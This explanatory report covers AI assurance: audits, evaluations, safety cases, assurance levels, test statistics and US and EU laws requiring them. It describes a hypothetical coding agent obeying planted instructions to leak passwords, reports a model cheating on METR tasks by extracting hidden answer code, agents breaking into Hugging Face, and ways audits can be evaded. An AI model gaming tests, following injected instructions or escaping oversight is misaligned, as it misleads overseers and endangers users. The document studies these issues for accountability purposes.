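# How AI audits, evaluations and safety cases connect to regulation, insurance, procurement and industry self-governance

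## Audits, evaluations and safety cases, and who uses them

Companies that build AI test their systems, and outsiders increasingly test them too. This work is called assurance, which means giving people outside a company justified confidence in a claim about an AI system or the company behind it. Its main tools are evaluations, which measure what a system can do or tends to do; audits, in which someone checks a system or an organisation against stated criteria; and safety cases, in which a developer argues from evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A test result or an audit report changes little until someone with power over the company, such as a regulator, an insurer, a customer or the company's own board, acts on it.

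Bogen (2025), in *Assessing AI*, a survey for the Center for Democracy & Technology, observed that people in the field often treat auditing, evaluation and assurance as interchangeable, and warned that the terms may lose their meaning. The differences matter because each tool produces a different kind of statement, and a reader who mistakes a test result for a judgement of safety will trust it too much.

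### Three tools and one coding agent

Larch, a hypothetical company, wants to release a coding agent, an AI system that reads a customer's software, edits the files and runs commands with little supervision. An attacker might hide an instruction in one of those files, and the agent might follow it.

Larch's engineers begin with an evaluation, which *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines as any activity that measures or analyses the properties of AI systems or of the organisations that run them. The engineers plant hidden instructions in 500 practice tasks and record the result: "In 4 of 500 tasks the agent obeyed a hidden instruction to send a password to an outside address."

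That is a failure rate of 0.8 per cent. At that rate, if attackers planted 10,000 such instructions a month, the agent would give away about 80 passwords. Whether Larch can accept that depends on where the agent runs and what other safeguards separate it from the outside world, and the test doesn't cover either.

The missing reasoning belongs in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) quotes the standard definition from older safety engineering, "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment. The British nuclear industry introduced the format in 1965. Larch's safety case fits in one sentence: "Customers can safely run the agent in a sealed environment without an internet connection, because no password can leave that environment even when the agent obeys a hidden instruction."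 The result of 4 in 500 is now part of the evidence for this argument, along with evidence that the seal holds. The argument does not cover customers who connect the agent to the internet.

Researchers disagree about how much a safety case should cover. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) presents it as one way for a developer to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. Feakins and colleagues object that much of the work on AI safety cases concentrates on release and covers development only briefly.

 

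Feakins and colleagues point out that aviation engineers call an aircraft safe because of decisions they made throughout its design, and that a test flight without a crash is only one part of the argument. The researchers also found a published AI safety case template that rested a claim of no new cyberattack risk directly on evidence, without an argument connecting the two. Safety engineers use the term "paper safety" for what results when a developer writes the safety case last, to justify a release already decided on.

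*Conformity assessment* (2020), the International Organization for Standardization's (ISO) vocabulary for testing and certification, defines an audit as gathering information about an object and evaluating it objectively against requirements. Someone must set those requirements before the audit begins. Larch's auditor uses the company's own release policy as the requirements, reads the records, interviews staff and reports: "Larch followed its policy in nine of eleven releases; in the other two, a manager approved the release before seeing the final test results."

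The same auditor can check both the evaluation and the safety case. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, describes how outsiders do this. They can rerun the 500 tasks, which would expose a scoring error but will repeat any badly chosen test. They can review the method, asking whether Larch's planted instructions resemble the ones real attackers write, though this alone will miss mistakes that appear only when the tests run. Or they can trace the whole argument from the four failures and the sealed environment to the decision to release.

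Buck, writing on the forum LessWrong, thinks one organisation should perhaps not do all of this. He distinguishes generating facts (attacking the agent to see what it does) from analysing evidence (judging whether the facts support the conclusion), doubts that the two need the same skills, and complains that *Frontier AI Auditing* conflates them. They disagree less than this suggests, because Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to subcontract or form consortia where one organisation lacks the expertise.

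Certification and accreditation are formal statements that may follow an assessment. In certification, an independent body confirms that a product or organisation meets specified requirements. In accreditation, a higher body confirms that the certifier itself is competent and impartial. Larch might obtain a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI. UKAS, the British national accreditation body, has been developing accreditation for the firms that issue such certificates. Accreditation is not compulsory, and ISO cautions that a certifier without it is not necessarily disreputable. According to the ISO vocabulary, a certificate gives no contractual or legal guarantee by itself. It has such force only if a law, contract or insurance policy refers to it.

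### From claim to consequence

A finding changes somebody's behaviour through five links: a claim, the evidence for it, an assessor who examines the evidence, a recipient who reads the conclusion, and a consequence. Suppose a bank is considering Larch's agent. Larch claims that passwords cannot leave the sealed environment, and its evidence is the test results and the design of the seal. A security laboratory examines both and reports to the bank's purchasing department, and the bank then signs the contract or declines. If the laboratory reports only to Larch's engineers, they may fix a bug, but the bank has to decide without knowing what the laboratory found.

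A real chain began to form in November 2026. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had agreed to give four outside organisations access to its internal models and systems. Earlier that year its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One of the four is Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers. Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quoted the terms. A team of six will spend four months on four claims:

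- training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions;
- strong tests do not bring out such behaviour;
- models have not attempted it during internal use;
- monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

The evidence includes unreleased models, training data and records of flagged behaviour. The public will receive two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how a removal affects its conclusions.

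The last link is the least settled. Nobody required OpenAI to enter the arrangement, as Zvi notes, and OpenAI describes it as support for its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement from September 2026. If Apollo finds that one of the claims fails, OpenAI's managers decide what to do, unless a regulator, a customer or a court takes up the report.

Publishing all the evidence would not remove the need for an assessor. Brundage and colleagues argue that many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and that interpreting them takes expertise. A full description of Larch's defences would help attackers evade them, and few banks employ anybody who can judge whether 500 tests are enough. Even assessors struggle to get the information they need. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) lists commercial confidentiality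 and the fear of exposing systems to attack among the reasons firms withhold it from them.

When evidence is private, an assessor usually reads it and publishes a conclusion. Buck calls this "evidence-laundering", without meaning it as an insult, and tests for it by asking whether the conclusion relied on facts that the report does not state. If it did, the reader has to trust the assessor. Brundage and colleagues propose a four-step scale, the AI Assurance Levels, for how much confidence an audit deserves.

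### Who assesses, and what they assess

ISO classifies assessments by the assessor's interest in the result. When Larch tests its own agent, the assessment is first-party, even if Larch hires an outside consultant but controls the work. When the bank tests the agent before buying, the assessment is second-party, because the bank has an interest as a user. When a laboratory that is independent of Larch and has no interest as a user tests the agent, the assessment is third-party, and only a third party can certify. ISO's examples of second parties include regulators that protect consumers, because they represent users, although they would be called independent in everyday speech.

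Independence can vary widely within these categories. Bogen looks at who decides which systems an assessor may examine, what questions it may ask and what becomes public. The OpenAI programme drew criticism on these points within days. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that the assessors had very narrow access, that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such arrangements, that it expects to deepen them, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees it has not already approved.

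What an assessment covers matters as much as who carries it out. The agent that Larch's customers use is a system made up of a model (the trained network that produces text and commands) and the filters, permissions and sealed environment that Larch has put around it. Testers who examine only the model learn what it can do but nothing about the filters. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes how US government testers examined ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. The testers first thought that the software flaws they had found were harmless, but then discovered that an attacker could exploit them by also hijacking the agent, which a test of the model alone could not have shown.

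A third kind of assessment covers the whole company: who can stop a release, how well the company guards its models against theft, and what its staff do with systems that customers never see. Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors need this wider view because a model can cause harm before it goes on sale. The Hugging Face break-in supports their argument, since the agents came from OpenAI's internal testing, not from a product on sale. Yet Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, outside assessment dealt mostly with models and systems and seldom with the organisation.

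### The four channels

Findings have consequences by four routes, called channels here.

**Regulation.** A public authority decides whether a company has met its legal duties and, in some industries, whether it may operate at all. It can impose fines, order changes or refuse permission. Governments need not do the checking themselves. Brundage and colleagues favour the division of labour used in financial auditing, where private firms examine the accounts, while public bodies set the rules and punish negligent auditors.

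**Insurance.** Insurers can use findings to decide whether to cover a company's losses, on what terms and at what price. A good finding can lower the premium, while a bad one can raise it or lead the insurer to exclude some kinds of loss. Without reliable findings, the insurer cannot tell careful companies from careless ones. If it charges both the same, the careful ones have reason to leave, and the remaining customers cost more to insure. Some insurers have responded to the uncertainty by excluding harm from AI altogether. Brundage and colleagues expect audits to help, though several of them work for organisations that assess or insure AI and would gain from demand for audits.

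**Procurement.** A government department or private firm decides whether to buy a system and what to demand in the contract. The supplier's reward for meeting those demands is the sale. A large customer can ask for evidence that no law requires, and can end the contract if the supplier stops providing it. *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*, by the British technology trade body techUK, claims that purchasing teams are beginning to treat AI governance as a contractual obligation. This is a trade body's impression of its own market, and it does not establish how often suppliers lose sales because of poor findings.

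**Self-governance.** A company's executives and board decide whether to train, release or hold back a system. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI said that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and again before release to customers. It also said it had introduced safety cases and was holding back models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee these decisions. Holding back a model can cause long delays and large losses in sales, but the people who make that decision answer to the company that bears those losses. Self-governance also contributes to regulation. In May 2026, OpenAI published a framework explaining how its practices fit the legal requirements emerging in California and the European Union (OpenAI 2026).

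Courts and investors act through these channels. A court can enforce the law that a regulator relies on, award damages that an insurer must pay, or decide what a supplier promised a buyer. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, and the attorney general alleged, according to ITPro, that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". An audit can help a defendant by documenting that the company took reasonable care, but it could as easily help the other side if the company ignored a warning.

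Investors have influence over a developer's board because they decide whether to supply capital and at what price. According to techUK, they now ask for assurance evidence before they invest. ISO's vocabulary classes an investor's own checks as first-party, like the developer's, so a regulator or insurer has reason not to treat an investor's approval as independent confirmation.

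## What a report must state before an outsider can rely on it

Larch pays a security laboratory to test its coding agent, then sends the laboratory's report to a bank that is thinking of buying. The bank did not choose the questions or watch the tests. If the laboratory wrote only "We found no serious problems with the agent", the bank has learned almost nothing. It could do more with this:

> "Between 3 and 28 August 2026 we tested version 3.2 of the agent in its sealed environment. Larch requires that no password leave that environment. Larch let us use the running system and read its network settings, but did not show us the code that seals the environment. No password left in 300 attempts, so we are 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of similar attempts would succeed. This conclusion lapses when Larch changes the model or opens a network connection, and in any case on 28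 February 2027."

The bank now knows what the laboratory tested (the scope), what counted as a pass (the criterion), what Larch let the testers see (the access), how confident they are, when they ran the tests, and what would make their conclusion outdated.

### Scope, criterion and access

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to list what they left out and say whether they lacked the resources, the item did not apply, or the company refused access. Omissions matter because an accurate finding about one system can mislead a reader about the rest of the company. A developer's main product may be well controlled while an internal tool with wider permissions is not. Or the company may secure its public service but leave the servers that store its models exposed, so that a thief could take a model without the safeguards the auditor tested.

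The criterion is harder to supply. Brundage and colleagues found no generally accepted audit criteria detailed enough for frontier AI, and few laws set substantive ones. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that without technical standards, assessors design their tests differently and readers struggle to compare the results. Two laboratories can therefore pass the same agent against different requirements, so the bank needs to see the requirement each one used along with the result.

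If the laboratory does not describe its access, the bank cannot tell whether the laboratory looked and found nothing or was unable to look. The Forum, whose members would have to grant this access, recommends that developers give assessors only the information they need and protect training data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Brundage and colleagues want access deep enough to convince a sceptical outsider. They argue that if a company refuses it without good reason, the auditor should draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do.

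Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, built this point into the verdict itself. Their framework, designed at Carnegie Mellon University, is for outsiders who assess an AI system in an ordinary firm or public agency. The assessor interviews people in six roles, from the leaders who wanted the system to the people it affects, about every stage from the business case to monitoring after launch. The assessor also collects data, code and documents, then scores each topic twice, once for how the team worked and once for what came of it, on a scale from "lagging" to "industry-leading". The system as a whole receives one of four grades:

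- the assessor had too little access to judge;
- access was adequate, but the system falls short of baseline expectations;
- the system meets the baseline, without evidence that it meets best practice;
- the system meets best practice.

The researchers tried the framework on two systems. One was a tool for tagging business documents, which a large private firm had already retired; they interviewed four of the firm's staff. The other was a system for allocating housing assistance that a public agency was still testing; they interviewed seven people there. The interviews revealed problems that a test of the model would have missed. A designer of the tagging tool said that the team had been "building something that no one was asking for", and a user of the housing system could not find out how it affected applicants. Six outside experts saw a ten-minute presentation and mostly judged the framework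 sound and easy to learn. However, one thought it suited general-purpose AI less well, and another could not imagine any organisation they had worked with submitting to it.

This is thin evidence, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge. They ran both trials themselves. They did not collect the data, performance results or documents, so they tried out the interviews but not the half of the framework that scores outcomes. They also did not follow the organisations to see whether anything improved. The accounting firm PwC, which would gain from a market in AI assurance, helped fund the work.

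### The AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose a four-step scale of assurance for audits of frontier developers, from AAL-1 to AAL-4. An auditor could report with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor, so a high level does not mean a good result.

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor takes on trust | What may escape the audit | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
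| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; tests several versions of a system from outside and reads some internal documents | Most of the company's own statements | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; partial access to the model's internals, plus logs, incident records and staff interviews | That the samples represent the rest, and that the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | Problems in areas outside the sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
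| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to models, training data and relevant internal messages, with authority to examine anything | That the monitoring works, and that at least one auditor is honest and competent | Collusion; tampering with the monitoring or the hardware | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, short-notice inspections and several independent teams | Little beyond well-studied cryptography | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

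At AAL-1, the laboratory would attack Larch's agent for a few weeks and accept Larch's word that customers receive the same version. At AAL-2, it would check that claim, rerun some of Larch's own tests and ask managers how they approve releases in practice. At AAL-3, it would watch those approvals as they happened. AAL-4 is for readers who assume Larch would cheat if it could. Brundage and colleagues borrow its standard from arms treaty verification.

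They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for every frontier developer and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced, which might mean companies that in the past year produced a system within three months of the state of the art. In January 2026 they expected AAL-2 to become feasible by the middle of that year. OpenAI's arrangement with Apollo Research resembles AAL-2 in its length and in its access to training data and incident records. AAL-3 would also require continuing access to internal messages about safety. According to Von Arx, OpenAI's assessors don't have that access.

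AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible, chiefly because an auditor would have to know that no relevant information was missing. An employee can quickly switch off a safety feature or carry a model out of the building on a USB stick. Auditors could look for hidden models by accounting for all the work that a company's chips perform, since secret training would show up as unexplained use, but nobody can yet do this reliably. The records that would satisfy a sceptic also tend to contain trade secrets. Zero-knowledge proofs partly solve this problem by letting a company prove a statement about its model without revealing the model, but they still require too much computing power for practical use at scale. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried out evaluations inside protected hardware, though only on small systems not in commercial use. Even complete information would soon go out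 of date without constant monitoring. Brundage and colleagues thought that, with significant investment, AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by the end of that year.

The paper that proposes the levels describes them as preliminary sketches. If a bank's contract specified only "AAL-2", the parties could disagree about what the auditor had to examine, so for now the bank would do better to list the access and tests it wants.

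### From a test score to a risk estimate

The laboratory's "95 per cent confident" comes from a short calculation. If the agent fails at a true rate *p*, its chance of getting through 300 independent trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. When *p* is 1 per cent, that chance is about 5 per cent. A laboratory that sees no failures can therefore rule out rates above 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three, which puts the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate at roughly 3/*n* after *n* trials without a failure.

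If customers use the agent a million times a day, an upper bound of one per cent allows up to 10,000 failures a day. The true number may be far lower, even zero, but the test cannot show that. To lower the bound to ten failures a day, the laboratory would need about 300,000 trials without a failure.

The same arithmetic applies when a test finds failures. Larch's earlier 4 failures in 500 tasks are compatible with a true rate of about 1.8 per cent. At that rate, the agent might give away 180 passwords a month instead of 80.

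Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated how often an unsafe model would by luck pass AdvBench, a common public test of 520 prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. A model that gives a harmful answer once in 100 prompts has a 0.5 per cent chance of giving none in all 520. That chance rises to 59 per cent for a model that gives one in 1,000 prompts, and to 95 per cent for one in 10,000. Kaur, who works at the research arm of a security firm, concludes that critics exaggerate when they call safety tests nearly worthless. Tests of this size are good evidence about common failures but very poor evidence about rare, catastrophic ones.

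All these figures hold only if the trials are independent, and they seldom are. Test writers usually start with a few templates and vary the wording, and a model that resists one version will tend to resist the others. Suppose Larch's 300 attempts consist of 30 templates with ten variants each, and that results within a template are only slightly correlated (0.1 on a scale where 1 means identical). The standard correction divides the number of trials by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.1, so the 300 attempts carry about as much information as 158 independent ones. The upper bound rises from 1 to about 1.9 per cent, or 19,000 failures a day. Kaur treats this correction as a rough guide and recommends that evaluators model the correlation directly.

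Published results often omit the information a reader would need to correct them. In its report on Claude 2, Anthropic stated that 4 of 328 prompts had produced a response worse than a standard refusal. Kaur points out that Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt but did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were bad. Readers therefore cannot calculate the failure rate per response, which is the rate that matters to users. In nine such documents from frontier developers, Kaur found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both failures and trials, and none that gave the correlation between trials.

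Tests can also differ from how customers use a system. Kaur compared the prompts in two public safety tests with 9,089 real questions that people had asked chatbots. The test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real questions. The comparison is weak evidence about attackers, whose prompts may well resemble the test prompts, and Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could be used to check. But a clean result on one kind of prompt puts no limit on the failure rate for another kind, unless the assessor can give a reason to expect similar results on both. Attackers also don't pick prompts at random, and they will reuse one that works.

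A laboratory also cannot count kinds of failure it has not yet seen. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) proposes an upper limit on the chance of meeting one, which testers can update after every trial. The researchers checked the method by repeatedly drawing 3,000 sessions at random from a set of 4,961 whose failures they had already classified, so they could compare the limit with the true chance. Larch's laboratory has no such complete record, and what Larch's customers do with the system is not a random sample of the tests.

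When failures are too rare to find with any practical number of prompts, Kaur recommends using skilled attackers who adapt to what they see, because one such campaign can provide more evidence than a long list of fixed prompts. In Kaur's illustration, a campaign would break 90 per cent of unsafe models but only 10 per cent of safe ones. If it fails to break a model, that result provides as much evidence as about 4,400 fixed prompts aimed at a failure that occurs once in 1,000. To show that a campaign is this good, testers must first try it on a model they know to be unsafe, and developers almost never report doing this.

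Even with a sound failure rate, estimating risk also requires knowing what other safeguards exist, how often attackers try and how much damage they do. For example, a thousand stolen passwords cost the bank nothing if they never leave a sealed environment, but one that opens its payment system could cost it millions.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and the trouble with thresholds

Laws and contracts need numbers that come out the same whoever does the scoring. METR, a non-profit research group, could not produce such a number when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June (METR, 2026). METR reports a "50 per cent time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model completes half the time. The time horizon does not show how long a model can keep running (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026). The test used more than 100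 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day (Transformer, *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*).

The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same set-up. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. When METR counted cheating as failure, as it normally does, the time horizon was 11.3 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. When it excluded the attempts that involved cheating, it lost all its data on several of the longest and most informative tasks, and the estimate rose to 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. When it counted cheating as success, the estimate exceeded 270 hours, far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. METR considers none of the three estimates robust.

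If a law placed extra duties on any model with a time horizon above 24 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would be exempt under METR's usual rule and covered under either of the others. Lawmakers could write the usual rule into the law, but the model's interval under that rule, 5 to 40 hours, would still include the threshold. They would also create a strange incentive, because a model that cheats more scores as less capable, and its developer could avoid the duties as a result. An insurance policy or purchase contract with the same threshold would have the same problems.

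METR judged that the model would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. It based this judgment on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied. A regulator can weigh the judgment as expert opinion, provided it knows where the evidence came from.

METR also disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post, and that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on confidential information. METR did not change its conclusions after the review, but it warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. Readers need to know when a company has the right to block conclusions, even if it does not use it.

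### When a conclusion lapses

A developer can change its system the day after an audit ends. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an accurate conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks. They propose that every certificate list the model version, the safety settings and how customers access the system, and that it lapse or drop to a lower level when any of these changes significantly.

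An earlier METR evaluation shows how a finding about one model can be extended to a later one if certain conditions hold. METR had concluded that small improvements on OpenAI's GPT-5 were unlikely to create certain risks, such as a model that copies itself and operates out of human control. It extended this conclusion to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max because it believed that nothing critical to those risks had changed in the model's design, its training incentives or what it was able to do in the world. If there had been such a change, METR would have had to make a new argument.

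The parts of a company change at different speeds, so Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors review slow-moving matters, such as who can stop a release, once or twice a year. They also suggest another review after each major release or serious incident, and automatic monitoring of the running system's behaviour. Financial auditors have thresholds for what counts as a material change, but AI auditors have not agreed how large a gain in capability should trigger a new assessment. If every minor update voided the certificate, Larch would seldom hold a valid one, but under a looser rule a dangerous update might go unassessed.

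The bank also needs to know when the conclusion has lapsed. Larch will be the first to know about a listed change, so the contract should require it to tell both the laboratory and the bank before making one. The fixed end date protects the bank if Larch forgets.

### One report, four readers

A regulator, an insurer, a buyer and Larch's own board would each come to the same findings with a different question.

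| Reader | Question | What helps in the findings on Larch | What the reader still needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Has Larch breached a duty? | In two of eleven releases, a manager gave approval before seeing the final test results | A rule that this conduct breaks |
| Insurer | How often will losses occur, and how large will they be? | The failure rate and its upper bound | The number of attacks, the share that cause a loss, and the cost of each |
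| Buyer | Is the agent fit for our use? | No password left the sealed environment in 300 attempts | Tests on the buyer's own software and connections |
| Board | Should we release, restrict or delay? | The failures, and the problems that remain open | The harm that a release could do, and the cost of waiting |

A finding that settles one reader's question may be of little use to another. The two early approvals may prove a breach even if neither release harmed anyone. Because a breach can occur without harm, the approvals give an insurer little information about how often losses occur, which it must estimate to set a premium. Similarly, the 300 clean attempts might satisfy a bank that keeps the agent isolated, but not one that plans to connect it to the internet.

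The readers also need different amounts of proof, because mistakes are worse for some than for others. Kaur describes a regulator who considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and who initially considers two failure rates equally likely, one twice the other. The regulator needs 915 trials without a failure before allowing the release if the higher rate is 1 in 100, and 92,097 if it is 1 in 10,000. A buyer who can switch the agent off at the first sign of trouble could reasonably accept fewer trials.

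The four will not all see the same document either. Brundage and colleagues would give the full report to the board, the relevant executives and sometimes regulators. Outsiders would receive a standard summary of the scope, the assurance level and the conclusions, and the auditor would attest that any summary the company publishes is fair. An insurer or bank that depends on the summary should therefore ask for the number of trials and failures, and the conditions under which the conclusion lapses, before signing.

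## Laws that require audits, testing or published safety plans

Larch chose to hire its auditor because it wanted to sell to a bank. A law can instead require a developer to publish a safety plan, hire an auditor, open its model to a regulator or obtain a certificate before selling. By December 2026, legislators in the United States and the European Union had adopted all of these requirements. The laws differ most in what happens after a bad result.

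### Publishing a plan and reporting incidents

The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), usually called SB 53, applies to companies that train a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It places the most duties on those whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. Each of these large developers must publish a "frontier AI framework" that explains its approach to ten subjects, including how it decides whether a model could be dangerous, what safeguards it then applies, how it protects model weights, and how it controls models that only its own staff use. The developer must also follow its framework.

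The framework only has to address catastrophic risk, which means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. An agent that gives away a bank's passwords would rarely cause harm on that scale.

Before releasing a new model, a large developer must publish summaries of its risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used none can apparently comply by saying so. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation, including when a company breaks its own framework. But no outsider has to inspect the company,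 so the attorney general depends largely on what the company publishes and reports and what its employees disclose.

The definition of an incident narrows this further, because loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. The break-in at Hugging Face would not have met that part of the definition unless it had hurt somebody. A separate clause covers models that deceive their developers to evade controls, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

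New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, follows the same design but has a shorter incident-reporting deadline of 72 hours. Neither state requires an independent audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

### Hiring an auditor every year

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) repeats most of California's definitions and adds a requirement that large developers be audited every year from January 2028. Companies that become large developers later have 90 days to hire an auditor. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the delay until 2028 as time for the field to build the expertise the audits will require.

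The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the section of the Act that requires it to publish and follow a framework. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible have the power to do the job. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make the auditor's payment depend on the result.

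The developer must give the auditor access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of what it has published. However, it may require the auditor to read this material on its premises, and may forbid notes and copies. Without notes, an auditor will find it hard to defend a finding that the developer disputes.

### Letting the regulator test the model

The EU's AI Act gives this power to the European Commission, which acts through its AI Office. The relevant rules cover general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, falls into this category. Providers must test these models (including with simulated attacks), assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

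Under Article 92 of the EU AI Act, the AI Office may evaluate a model itself when the documents it has obtained are not enough to judge compliance, or when it wants to investigate a systemic risk. It can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation and can demand access to the model, including its source code. Article 93 allows the Commission to request that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If a provider refuses access or ignores such a request, the Commission can fine it under Article 101 up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has had these powers since August 2026.

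Companies still do most of the testing themselves. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which providers can voluntarily follow to show compliance, commits signatories to having qualified independent evaluators test their models as well, unless the model is at least as safe as a comparable one already assessed, or the signatory searched early for a qualified evaluator and could not find one. The second exception is sensible while evaluators are scarce, but it also means that a shortage weakens the commitment.

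### Certifying before sale

The EU's AI Act borrows from product safety law to regulate AI systems it classes as high-risk, such as software that ranks job applicants or scores borrowers. Before selling such a system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks it against legal requirements on data quality, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and security. The provider then signs a declaration that the system complies and attaches the CE mark, which is also used on toys and electrical goods.

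For most of the listed uses, the provider carries out the assessment itself. Outside bodies take part for some biometric systems and for AI in products that already need outside approval, such as medical devices. A hiring tool can therefore reach the market without outside review, although national authorities can later order corrections or a recall.

The EU has postponed these duties to December 2027 for the listed uses and August 2028 for AI inside regulated products, mainly because the technical standards were late. Companies would have had to prove, for example, that a system was accurate enough, without a standard for measuring accuracy.

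| Law | Who is covered | What is checked, and against what | Assessor | Who receives the result | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers above 10²⁶ operations; main duties above $500 million in revenue | Conduct, against the company's own framework | No outsider required | The public; the Office of Emergency Services for incidents and internal risks | Up to $1 million per violation |
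| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Similar to California | Similar to California | No outsider required | The public and the state | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| Illinois SB 315, audits from 2028 | Same thresholds as California | Conduct, against the company's own framework and the Act's publication duties | Auditor hired by the company | The company first; then the public, the emergency agency and the attorney general, with redactions | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
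| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Models and risk management, against duties in the Act | The company and outside evaluators; the AI Office or its experts | The AI Office | Restriction or recall; up to 3 per cent of turnover or €15 million |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems, from December 2027 | Providers of AI for listed uses or inside regulated products | The system, against legal requirements and technical standards | Usually the provider; outside bodies in some cases | The provider; national authorities on request | No lawful sale until corrected; later recall or fines |

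None of these laws makes the developer of a general-purpose model wait for a government's approval before release.

### A plan the company wrote itself

Under all three state laws, compliance depends mainly on whether a company follows a document it wrote itself. Suppose Larch promises in its framework that no manager will approve a release before reading the final test results. A rival promises only to "take relevant test results into account". Managers at both companies then approve two releases before reading the final results. Larch has broken its framework and may owe a penalty, while the rival has probably complied. An audit would make the rival look safer, even though the two companies behaved identically and Larch had set itself the higher standard.

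The easiest way for a developer to avoid a penalty is therefore to promise less. It can also amend its framework. California and Illinois require it to publish a material change, with a justification, within 30 days of making it, but no official has to approve the change. Larch would remain liable for the two early approvals, but could delete the rule before the next audit. Illinois's requirement that auditors follow "generally accepted auditing standards" doesn't solve this problem, because those standards govern how an auditor works and don't specify what a safe developer would do.

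The argument for flexible criteria is that little is known about which criteria are right. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that evaluations often don't measure what assessors want them to, and that experts disagree widely about which risks matter most and how they would arise. A measure fixed in law could fail, as METR's time horizon did with GPT-5.6 Sol. A framework can change as testing improves and vary between companies whose systems differ.

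Flexible laws also make companies' own promises legally enforceable. California's legislators found that the major developers already published frameworks as an industry practice, but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. Under SB 53, a company that breaks its own safety policy risks a lawsuit, where before it mostly risked embarrassment. The public can also compare its policy with those of its competitors.

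This defence works better for technical thresholds than for procedures. Nobody can yet state with confidence how well a model must resist attack before its release is acceptable. But a legislature could, without further research, require that whoever approves a release has read the test results, or that a named person can stop the release. Statutes could set such minimum procedures and leave the technical thresholds to each company.

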